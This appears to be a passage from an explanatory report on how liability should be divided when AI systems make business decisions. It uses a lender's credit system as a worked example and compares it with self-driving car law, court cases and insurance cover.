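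*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with the first analytical work on how liability rules change behaviour. His best-known idea is to place the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can avoid it most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that courts decide only which party is better placed to weigh the costs and act on the answer, rather than work out the right precaution themselves.

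Suppose the lender's system misreads payslips that have an unusual layout. The supplier could fix this once for all its customers, whereas each lender would have to pay someone to check every payslip against the figures on the screen. The supplier is the least-cost avoider and should bear the loss.

Shavell warns that this reasoning works only when one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. For most accidents, both parties should do something.

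### Ten thousand loan decisions

Suppose the lender makes 400 loan decisions a day for 25 days, or 10,000 in total. The system gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs an applicant $5,000. A token review costs $1 a file and catches 5% of the errors, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands late in a session. A careful review costs $20 a file and catches 60%.

| Review | Cost of review | Harm to applicants | Total cost | Lender's cost if one victim in ten claims | Lender's cost if a signature also halves damages |
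|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Token | $10,000 | $950,000 | $960,000 | $105,000 | $57,500 |
| Careful | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 | $220,000 |

Careful review has by far the lowest total cost, and a lender that had to compensate every victim would choose it. But many victims never learn that there was an error, and others can't prove it. If only one victim in ten claims compensation, the lender saves money by skipping review altogether. About 35% of victims would have to claim before careful review became the lender's cheapest option.

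Now suppose courts halve damages whenever a person has signed the file, because they take the signature as evidence of care. Token review becomes the lender's cheapest choice. It saves the lender $42,500 compared with no review, while applicants still lose $950,000. Careful review would pay off only if about 70% of victims claimed, double the share needed without the discount.

Courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding ten times the loss, which would give each applicant who won a claim $50,000, but they are unlikely to do that for an honest mistake. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, treats the chance of escaping a lawsuit as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. Here that factor favours regulation, because a regulator doesn't have to wait for anyone to complain. It can require lenders to plant known errors in the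 queue and report how many their officers catch.

The missing claims also give the lender a reason to prefer a system that declines too many people, because the lender loses its own money on every bad loan but pays for only a tenth of the harm from wrong refusals.

### Negligence or strict liability?

If every victim makes a claim and courts know what a careful lender would do, negligence and strict liability both lead the lender to review carefully. Under strict liability, the lender pays for every error, so it chooses the level of review that minimizes the combined cost of review and errors. Under negligence, it can spend $200,000 on careful review and owe nothing, or spend $10,000 on token review and owe $950,000.

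Negligence and strict liability differ in how much lending they encourage. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, points out that drivers who are liable only when careless have no reason to drive less, even though careful drivers also hit pedestrians. Similarly, even after a careful review, the lender's errors cost applicants $400,000, or $40 per application. Under negligence, a careful lender doesn't pay that $40, so it may seek extra applications that earn it $15 each. Unless borrowers gain at least $25 from each one, these applications leave people worse off overall. Under strict liability, the lender pays the $40, so it takes that loss into account.

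Competition could restrain the lender if applicants knew how often each lender made mistakes, but they can't tell which lender misreads payslips. Shavell gives the example of restaurants whose diners know only the average risk of food poisoning. A cleaner restaurant can't charge more for its meals, so no restaurant has a reason to be cleaner.

Negligence also encourages firms to concentrate on precautions that a court can check. A court can't find out how often a driver looked in the mirror, so the threat of liability does little to make drivers look. At the lender, a court can examine the quota, the training certificates and the log of approvals, but it can't easily tell whether the officer was paying attention. Shavell adds that a doctor who fears a mistaken verdict may order a redundant test because it is easy to prove. A lender might require a signature on every file for the same reason.

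Strict liability avoids this problem because the lender pays for the errors its officer misses, whatever the log records. It also removes the legal risk of testing the officer, because the lender already pays for every error and counting them does not increase its liability.

The main economic objection to strict liability is that it makes victims careless. A loan applicant who expects full compensation has little reason to check the salary on the form before sending it. Shavell's solution is to free the lender from liability when the applicant was careless, but then courts have to judge the applicant's conduct instead of the lender's.

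Courts would probably not apply strict liability here in any case, because they generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should not require the activity to be uncommon, but lending with AI would be hard to classify as dangerous, too.

### When the defendant can't pay

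Liability has little effect beyond what a person can pay. In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. They take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since 70% of the premium would cover damages they would never have paid themselves.

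A credit officer with $30,000 in savings could not pay for the $950,000 of harm that token review of 10,000 files leaves. Making the officer liable for all of it would hardly work better than a $30,000 fine, and it might also deter sensible people from taking the job.

Shavell thinks the problem is milder under negligence, because a poor defendant who takes proper care escapes liability completely, which is worth more than reducing the chance of an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan dispute this in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (2005). Either way, negligence doesn't help an officer who can't take proper care in 72 seconds.

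The officer's lack of money is one of the best economic arguments for vicarious liability. The lender can pay more than the officer, and it hires the staff and sets the quota. Shavell expects an employer that is liable for its employees to organise their work more safely. The employer also often knows better than a court whether an employee was careless.

The company nearest the decision may be poorer than its supplier, as when a small lender buys its system from a giant software company. It then makes sense for the supplier to bear some of the liability. But if the supplier is a start-up with $100,000 in assets, no liability rule will make it spend $150,000 on a better system just to avoid damages. Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can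 also keep companies that would have done little harm out of the market.

### Who pays for a better system?

Suppose the supplier can halve the errors for $150,000. With this upgrade and no review, the total cost is $650,000, including $500,000 of harm. With careful review and no upgrade, the total is $600,000. Doing both gives the lowest total, $550,000, which consists of $150,000 for the upgrade, $200,000 for the review and $200,000 of remaining harm.

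A court looking for a single least-cost avoider would choose the lender, because $600,000 is less than $650,000. The supplier would then have no reason of its own to improve the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the general problem that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party with nothing at stake will do too little.

Splitting liability equally doesn't solve this. If every victim claims and the lender reviews carefully, the upgrade prevents $200,000 of harm but saves the supplier only its half, $100,000, which is less than the upgrade costs.

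Dividing liability by fault works better, at least in theory. Suppose courts expect the upgrade from the supplier and careful review from the lender, and a company that does its part owes nothing. If the lender reviews carefully, the supplier can spend $150,000 on the upgrade or face $400,000 in damages. If the supplier upgrades, the lender can spend $200,000 on careful review or face at least $475,000 in damages. Both companies therefore do their part. But courts have to know what each precaution costs and how well it works, and applicants bear the remaining $200,000 in losses.

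A contract can achieve the same result even if the court knows none of this. If the lender has to compensate every victim, the upgrade saves it $200,000. The lender could pay the supplier $175,000 for it, and each company would be $25,000 better off.

That deal falls through if only one victim in ten claims. The lender then skips review, and the upgrade saves it just $50,000 in damages. The upgrade might still be worthwhile if the supplier could sell it to ten such lenders, saving them $500,000 in total. The supplier can spread the cost of a fix over many customers, which is a strong practical argument for involving it.

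The deal also falls through if the lender can't tell whether the supplier has improved the system. The supplier could promise to pay for every error, but then the lender would have no reason to review anything. Shavell describes a commercial freezer whose warranty covers the motor but not the coolant system, so that the manufacturer builds a reliable motor and the buyer looks after the coolant. Similarly, the supplier could cover misread payslips, and the lender could cover errors that only a conversation with the applicant would reveal.

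The lender might also promise its business partners extra compensation if its human review turns out to be a sham. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models whether courts would enforce such promises when the compensation exceeds the actual loss. The applicants, who lose the most, take no part in any of these negotiations.

### When the supplier should pay instead of the user

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models the choice between making the supplier liable and making the user liable. In the model, an expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For the lender, the safe action might be declining a loan, and the risky one making a loan that the borrower may be unable to repay. The risky action benefits the expert, but if it goes wrong, it damages the expert's reputation and harms someone else by more than the expert gains.

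The expert can buy an AI system's recommendation. The system is either reliable and gives the right recommendation, or hallucinating and no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the output, but a check catches only some hallucinations. The supplier can spend money to make the system more accurate than a publicly known baseline, but the expert can't see whether it has. De Chiara and colleagues also assume that both parties can pay any damages in full.

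If the expert is liable, they check exactly when checking is worth the effort, because they pay for all the harm. But the supplier spends nothing on accuracy, since it can't charge more for an improvement that the expert can't see.

If the supplier is liable, it invests, but the expert becomes less careful because they can leave the supplier to pay if they follow a wrong recommendation. If the damage to their reputation would be small, the expert accepts every favourable recommendation without checking.

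De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can be better only if it leads the expert to check. Otherwise, this rule sacrifices the supplier's investment for no benefit. As systems improve, checking finds fewer errors, and eventually making the supplier liable becomes better.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. The harm is five times the expert's gain, and a check catches 80% of hallucinations at 1% of the cost of the harm. A liable expert then checks when the system's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Making the supplier liable becomes better at about 65%, even though a liable expert would still check at that point, because the supplier's investment is by then worth more than the checks.

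The result depends heavily on how many hallucinations the check catches. If it caught fewer than about 11% and the other numbers stayed the same, the check would never be worth its cost, so making the expert liable would never be better. The lender's perfunctory review catches 5%, which is below that threshold.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the supplier liable if the expert checked, and the expert liable otherwise. This resembles a legal system that rewards sign-offs. It can encourage useful checks, but it can also lead experts to check only to shift the liability. If nobody else can verify what the check found, and the expert's reputation isn't at much risk, the expert may find a hallucination and go ahead anyway. Even if others can verify the result, a worse check is more tempting for some low-risk actions, because it is less likely to turn up anything that would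 leave the expert liable.

Much of the dilemma disappears if everyone can see how accurate the system is. The supplier can then charge for accuracy, so making the expert liable leads to both the right investment in accuracy and the right amount of checking. Public, independent tests of credit systems might therefore do more good than refining the division of liability.

### Other recent models

Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, find that making the user liable can lead the supplier to improve the system. In their model, the system is less accurate for a disadvantaged group, and the doctor is liable when it leads to the wrong treatment for someone in that group. A small increase in liability makes the doctor use the system less for those patients. A larger increase makes the supplier improve the system's accuracy for them, and the doctor's use of it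 recovers.

This differs from the result of De Chiara and colleagues mainly because the doctor knows how accurate the system is for each group. Luan and colleagues also find that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because the supplier may make the system much worse for one and only slightly better for the other. A lender facing a discrimination claim might similarly stop using its system for some applicants, who would then wait longer for a decision.

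Other work deals with the incentives of the person who checks the decisions. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on a result by Bastani and Cachon that rewards for catching errors, like penalties for missing them, have to grow as errors become rarer. Suppose a proper check catches 60% of errors and takes effort that the credit officer values at $2. If 2% of files contain an error, the lender has to pay about $167 per error caught to make the effort worthwhile. If only 0.2% do, it has to pay about $1,670.

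The proposed remedy is to mix in test items with known answers. If the lender plants errors in 5% of the files, about $67 per catch is enough, however good the system becomes. The lender can also use the planted errors to measure how many the officer finds.

### What the models leave out

De Chiara and colleagues assume that the same person does the checking and pays the damages. At the lender, the officer checks, a manager decides how long each check can take, and the company pays. Making the company liable improves the checking only if the manager responds by allowing more time for each check. The models also depend on people responding rationally to incentives, but an officer who badly wants to catch errors can still miss them because of tiredness or too much trust in the system.

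De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out competition between suppliers, defendants who can't pay, and contracts that reallocate the loss after harm occurs. They also assume that every victim gets full compensation, which is far from true in the lender's case.

Juries may not divide fault the way the models require. In some American states, a victim who is mostly at fault gets nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites Best and Donohue's finding that juries in these states were less likely to put the victim's share above 50% than juries in states without the cut-off. The paper tests whether mock jurors also adjust the shares in cases about generative AI. If real jurors do, companies will find it harder to predict how much a precaution will save them.

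An economist would count some of the $5,000 loss in the lender's example as a transfer rather than a cost to society, because a declined applicant who borrows elsewhere at a higher rate pays the extra interest to another lender. If $4,000 of each loss were a transfer, the 200 errors would cost society only $200,000. Careful review would then cost $200,000 to prevent $120,000 of harm, so by this measure it wouldn't be worth doing.

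The applicant would still be $5,000 poorer because of someone else's mistake. Shavell usually leaves distribution aside, arguing that governments can redistribute income through taxes and benefits. But taxes and benefits don't compensate an applicant whose payslip was misread by a lender.

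## How is liability divided for self-driving cars, and does that fit business decisions?

A person who has to supervise a car's software is usually responsible for how the car drives. Once the car can drive safely without supervision, Britain plans to hold a company responsible instead. A similar split could suit a lender well, because a person has more time to review a loan application than to react in traffic. But the laws on self-driving cars provide compensation for injuries and damaged property, so copying them wouldn't get a declined applicant any money.

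### Assistance or automation?

Engineers sort driving software into levels from 0 to 5, using a standard from the association SAE International. At level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the person can look away but must take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays within certain conditions, such as a mapped city in reasonable weather. A level 5 car could drive anywhere.

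The important legal line is between levels 2 and 3. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs someone watching to be safe is therefore not self-driving in law, however rarely that person has to act.

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that from 7 January 2027, companies can't market a car to British users as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. The concern is that drivers who buy assistance software will think they can stop paying attention.

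By this test, a credit system that needs an officer's approval for every recommendation is only driver assistance.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software approached at 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

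The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It registered that a crash was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, too late to avoid her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver to do that.

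Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which, according to its records, was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But it also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which Uber had done too little to prevent. Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. It filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the footage. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one.

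Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. Her lawyers also said that the show was playing on a different phone and that she was reading work messages.

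Vasquez is more to blame than the credit officer, because her only job was to watch the road. But Uber's choices were much like the lender's. Uber relied on one bored person to catch the system's errors, removed that person's colleague, and rarely checked whether the arrangement worked. Convicting a safety driver doesn't improve the software, but Uber could change it. After the crash it did, and it told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

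### A jury splits the fault

Vasquez worked for the company, but the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* was a customer, which is closer to the lender's relationship with its supplier.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died and Angulo was seriously injured.

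McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without intersections but let drivers switch it on almost anywhere. Tesla blamed McGee alone. The company argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

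In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. Tesla has to pay only its share of that, about $42.6 million. But the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone, so Tesla owes about $243 million altogether.

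The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which wants the appeal court to throw out the verdict, lists the case as pending.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for free enterprise, filed a brief challenging only the punitive damages. It points out that the case went to trial on strict liability, whereas Florida reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct. It says that Tesla followed industry standards, kept improving its warnings, and wasn't mainly at fault. A Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla on similar facts in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). The foundation also argues that the US Constitution allows no more in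 punitive damages here than in compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $43 million.

These arguments seem decent, and the punitive damages may well shrink or disappear, but the arguments don't affect the 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) argues that the verdict should warn Tesla that blaming the driver may not work with juries. One verdict is weak evidence for that, since Tesla had won earlier Autopilot trials in California. State legislatures could also change the rules. Electrek describes a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

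A careless loan officer may likewise reduce the liability of the lender's supplier without removing it. A supplier that knows its customers' officers approve 400 files a day, and does nothing to limit this, is somewhat like a carmaker that lets drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

### How Britain plans to divide it

*Benavides* took more than six years to reach a verdict, whereas the British scheme is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash.

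The government first authorises a vehicle to drive itself in particular places and circumstances, such as on motorways in dry weather. The vehicle must be able to do this safely and legally, to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

Each authorised vehicle then needs an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. This company must ensure the vehicle continues to meet the standard, and must have a good reputation and enough money. The government can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle does something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge with a person driving. Journeys with nobody in a position to take over, as in a driverless taxi, also need a licensed operator to detect problems and deal with them.

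Other self-driving cars still have someone in the driver's seat, whom the act calls the user-in-charge. Under section 47, this person isn't criminally liable for how the car drives while it's driving itself. A drunk user-in-charge would still be breaking the law, because the immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition.

Under section 48, a user-in-charge loses the immunity if they park illegally and walk away, don't pay a toll, or tamper with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it shouldn't. Most importantly, they also lose it if they don't take over in time.

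The act sets strict requirements for what counts as "in time". The car must issue a "transition demand" that the person can perceive, even if they have a disability. It must give them long enough to get ready and take control, and keep driving safely in the meantime. When the time runs out, it must alert them again and deal safely with the situation if they still don't respond. If it fails to do that and an offence results, the person keeps their immunity. Someone who does take over must drive carefully from then on, but isn't guilty of an offence that results purely from what the car did before.

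In a criminal case, however, the user-in-charge has to prove that the car was driving itself and that the time to take over hadn't run out. They will depend on the car's data for this.

The immunity only covers offences, and the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay for the damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driver's seat can also claim for their injuries. A victim who was partly to blame gets less. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, as HSF Kramer (2018) explains.

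### How much of this is in force?

The 2018 act's insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves, and the list seems to be empty so far.

Most of the 2024 act, including the authorisation scheme and the section 47 immunity, was not in force in June 2026. SHMA, a law firm, reports that the government plans to implement the act fully in 2027. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and a consultation on the draft closed in September. Permits for driverless taxi and bus services have been available since May 2026.

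Uber and the British software company Wayve started carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without using these permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that they licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A driver therefore has to sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout, even while the software is driving. Vasquez was in much the same position in Tempe.

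### Germany's technical supervisor

German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries and property damage from its operation, even if nobody was careless, and compulsory insurance pays. The victim's claim therefore hardly depends on who or what was driving. This rule long predates self-driving cars. In 2017, when Germany first allowed drivers to look away from the road, it doubled the keeper's maximum liability for cars driving in automated mode.

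A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" monitors them, usually from a control room. If a car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a van is blocking its lane, it can propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor, who approves or rejects it.

The supervisor's approval of a manoeuvre is the closest thing in traffic law to a loan officer's sign-off, but the supervisor is better protected. The supervisor has to approve a manoeuvre only if the car has provided enough data to judge the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. Otherwise the car stays stopped. The car's keeper also has to insure the supervisor against liability. A similar lending law wouldn't require a loan officer to approve a recommendation without enough information to judge it.

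### Companies that accept the blame

Some companies have offered to take responsibility without being legally required to. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz made a narrower promise for Drive Pilot, a level 3 system that it began selling in Germany in 2022, at first for motorway traffic below 60 km/h.

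These promises cost less than they seem to, because a manufacturer whose software causes a crash would probably have to pay under product liability anyway. They still help customers, who don't want to be blamed for reading a newspaper in a car designed to let them do so.

Robotaxi companies have less choice about accepting liability, because there's no driver in the car to blame. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, then part of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her at least $8 million, although the human driver had started the accident and fled.

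### What the insurance claims show

It's easier for a company to accept liability if its cars rarely crash. The best-known evidence comes from two studies that compared liability claims against Waymo, the American robotaxi company, with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Staff at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re produced both studies, so neither is independent, and Waymo had an interest in the result.

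The first, published in 2023, covered 3.8 million miles without a safety driver. Claims for property damage were 76% lower than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims. The second, from 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in four cities:

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

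The human figures come from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, and Waymo still did much better when the comparison included only recent cars with modern safety features. But two injury claims is a small number, and both were still open when the study came out. The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 25 million miles.

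The comparison is also with average drivers, including those who are drunk or looking for their phones. The British act sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. The results also may not apply elsewhere. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that safety claims based on American cities will hold on London's complex roads.

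Still, this is far better evidence than anyone has for a typical credit system. Insurers had counted human drivers' mistakes for decades, mostly because the people those drivers hit claimed compensation.

### Does the comparison hold?

People know when they have been in a crash, but an applicant who is wrongly refused usually doesn't know that the refusal was wrong. If an insurer had to pay first, as with self-driving cars in Britain, the one victim in ten who claimed in the earlier example would get the money sooner, but the other nine would still get nothing.

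Shavell proposed in 2020 that the owners of autonomous vehicles should pay damages for accidents to the state, to give everyone involved the right incentives. A similar scheme might work better for loans than for cars. A regulator could recheck a random sample of refusals, estimate the total harm, and charge the lender for all of it. The applicants would get nothing unless the regulator passed the money on.

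A lender also has no good human baseline, because the people it wrongly declines never appear in its figures. To learn about them, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants its system would otherwise decline. Some of these loans would go bad, but the results would give the regulator something like the claims record for human drivers.

It's fairly easy to define the conditions in which a credit system should work. For example, it might be authorised only for salaried applicants who ask for less than $20,000 and whose payslips have a familiar layout. But a recession can make the system's old data misleading without changing anything in an applicant's file, so the system might not detect the problem the way a car can detect heavy rain. Someone would have to check recent results regularly to see whether the authorisation is still justified.

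A person has much more time to take over a loan decision than to take over a car. Vasquez would have had 1.2 seconds if she had waited for the system to recognise the emergency, whereas the lender can give its officer twelve minutes or leave the file until the next day. If nobody takes over, a loan application can stay undecided, but a car has to find somewhere safe to stop while moving at speed.

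In both cars and business decisions, a request for a person to take over helps only if the system detects that it needs help. Uber's system tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognising the danger. A credit system that reads 52,000 as 5,200 may be as confident in its answer as if it had read the number correctly.

Records should be easier to keep for loans than for cars. German law already requires automated cars to record when control passes between the person and the system, and a lender can save every input, output and click at almost no cost. But those records may go unseen. Uber had video of its safety drivers and rarely watched it, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the San Francisco crash, omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The British act allows the government to make companies share data with insurers, and a lending law would need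 a similar rule to make lenders share data with applicants.

The insurer can pay first in Britain only because every car already has to have insurance, which is not true of credit systems.

### Injuries and wrong refusals

The most serious differences are in what the law compensates. Both the British and the German rules cover injuries and damage to property. One of the most ambitious American proposals, made in 2019 by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, would have manufacturers of highly automated cars finance a fund that compensates people without proof of fault, but only for bodily injury. A lending law that copied any of these would not compensate an applicant who paid $2,000 in extra interest.

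Parliament could extend such a law to financial losses, which seems manageable when each refusal affects only one applicant.

A wrong decision would be harder to define in business than in driving. Under the British act, a car commits a traffic infraction if a person in control would have committed an offence or owed a penalty charge. That works because thousands of traffic rules already apply to people. By the same test, a declined loan usually wouldn't count as wrong, because a person could lawfully have declined it too. A lender can turn someone down because of a bad guess about their future, or a policy that most people would find unfair, as long as the lender doesn't discriminate illegally or break some other rule.

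The main reason a car-type rule doesn't fit is that it moves liability from a person to a company, and in most wrong refusals there is no liability to move.

A new law could define a wrong narrowly, as a refusal that depended on a false fact. That would cover the misread salary but not an applicant with an unusual career whom the system scored too low, because there is no correct score to compare theirs with.

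### The credit officer as user-in-charge

Suppose a country adopted a rule like this, and the lender's 400 daily applications came under it.

| Rule for cars | Equivalent at the lender |
|---|---|
| The government authorises a car for certain places and circumstances | A regulator authorises the credit system for certain applicants and loans |
| An authorised entity keeps the car up to standard | The supplier keeps the system up to standard |
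| A licensed operator deals with problems on driverless journeys | The lender monitors the results and handles complaints |
| The user-in-charge isn't liable for how the car drives | The officer doesn't answer for files the system decided |
| The car gives the person enough time to take over, and copes if they don't | The officer gets twelve minutes for each file the system hands over, and an unreviewed file stays undecided |
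| The insurer pays the victim, then claims from whoever was responsible | The lender pays the applicant, then claims from the supplier |

The system would decide 360 applications and hand 40 to the officer. If it misread a salary in one of the 360, the applicant would claim from the lender, and the lender from the supplier. The officer would not be involved. If the officer misread a payslip in one of the 40, the lender would be liable only if a careful officer would have noticed the mistake.

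If a manager sent the officer 80 files instead of 40, the officer would have six minutes for each. If that wasn't long enough, the officer would keep the immunity and the lender would be responsible for the result. But an officer who changed an applicant's details so that the system would accept a case outside its authorisation would lose the immunity, as would a user-in-charge who tampers with a car.

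On the earlier assumptions, the system makes eight errors a day, and four of them are among the 360. If each of those four costs an applicant $5,000, the total is $20,000 a day, or $5 million over 250 working days. Applicants currently bear this cost, and the $120,000 a year that the supplier charges the lender doesn't include it. No supplier would accept full responsibility at that price. It would have to charge about $50 more for each of the 100,000 applications, or improve the system.

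Immunity for the officer would also have to stop the lender from disciplining officers for the system's decisions, because Section 47 only protects people from prosecution, and the officer's risk is losing their job.

### Should lenders have a rule like this?

The best argument for applying this approach to business decisions is that it would end token sign-offs. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint 2022 report led to the British act, stressed that people find passive monitoring hard. The act therefore doesn't let a company call a car self-driving if someone has to monitor it. Under a similar rule, a lender would need either a system good enough to decide alone, with a company vouching for it, or a person with enough time to make the decision. The lender couldn't give an officer 72 seconds a file and leave them to take the blame for the system's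 mistakes.

Awad and colleagues found that people tend to blame the driver more than the car when both have made mistakes. A rule that names the responsible company in advance reduces the effect of this tendency.

One objection is that the supplier shouldn't pay for what its customers do. Tesla's point about reckless drivers applies here too, since a lender could feed the system bad data or use it on the wrong borrowers. The British scheme partly deals with this by limiting authorisation to stated conditions and giving operators their own duties. But unlike a car, which has its sensors fitted at the factory, a credit system depends on whatever data each lender connects to it, so suppliers and lenders would argue far more often about who caused an error.

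Another objection is that strict rules might discourage systems that make better decisions than people. The Washington Legal Foundation makes this argument about punitive damages and car safety. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argued that once a supplier shows its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should apply a negligence test to the system instead of holding the supplier strictly liable. The objection has some merit, since Jansen and colleagues found that algorithms can do better than people at car lending. But Abbott's rule needs a human baseline, and nobody has one for wrongly refused loans.

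The cost of authorisation is a more practical problem. A regulator can test one type of car and authorise thousands of them. Lenders use many different credit models and retrain them often, so a regulator would have to do far more testing for each decision that authorisation protected. It might make sense to authorise only systems that large suppliers provide to many lenders.

A lender could adopt the parts of the self-driving car rules that fit its business without waiting for a law. It could write down which applications its system may decide alone and use its contract with the supplier to make the supplier responsible for documents the system misreads. It could also promise its officers in writing that nobody will discipline them over a file they didn't have twelve minutes to read.

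## What does insurance cover today when an AI system decides wrongly?

If someone sues a firm over a decision its AI system got wrong, the firm's ordinary liability insurance may well pay, because most policies don't mention AI. These policies almost never cover money the firm itself loses, such as the lender's $900,000 in bad loans. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from the policies that matter most for lending and hiring. It isn't clear whether those exclusions apply when a person signed off the decision.

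### Which policy pays for what?

Large firms usually buy several policies, each for a different kind of claim. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, written for companies that buy insurance, argues that many of these policies already cover harm from AI. *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that cover usually depends on what the claimant alleges rather than on the technology. For example, a job applicant who alleges discrimination has an employment claim, whether a manager or a program screened the application.

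| Policy | What it usually covers | What the lender could get |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage and a few other harms, such as defamation | Nothing for a wrongly refused loan |
| Professional liability, also known as errors and omissions | Other people's financial losses from careless professional work | Damages owed to a declined borrower, if the policy extends to lending |
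| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants | Damages owed to a rejected job applicant, but not to a borrower |
| Directors and officers | Claims against directors and senior managers | Defence costs if shareholders sue over the bad loans |
| Cyber | Hacking, data breaches and sometimes system failures | Nothing if the system was running normally |

Professional liability insurance is the best fit for a claim from the applicant whose salary the system misread, but it may not fit well. Insurers often write these policies to cover services to clients, and a rejected applicant never became a client. The insurer also pays damages only if the lender is legally liable, which it often isn't for a purely financial loss, so in practice the policy might mostly cover the lender's legal fees.

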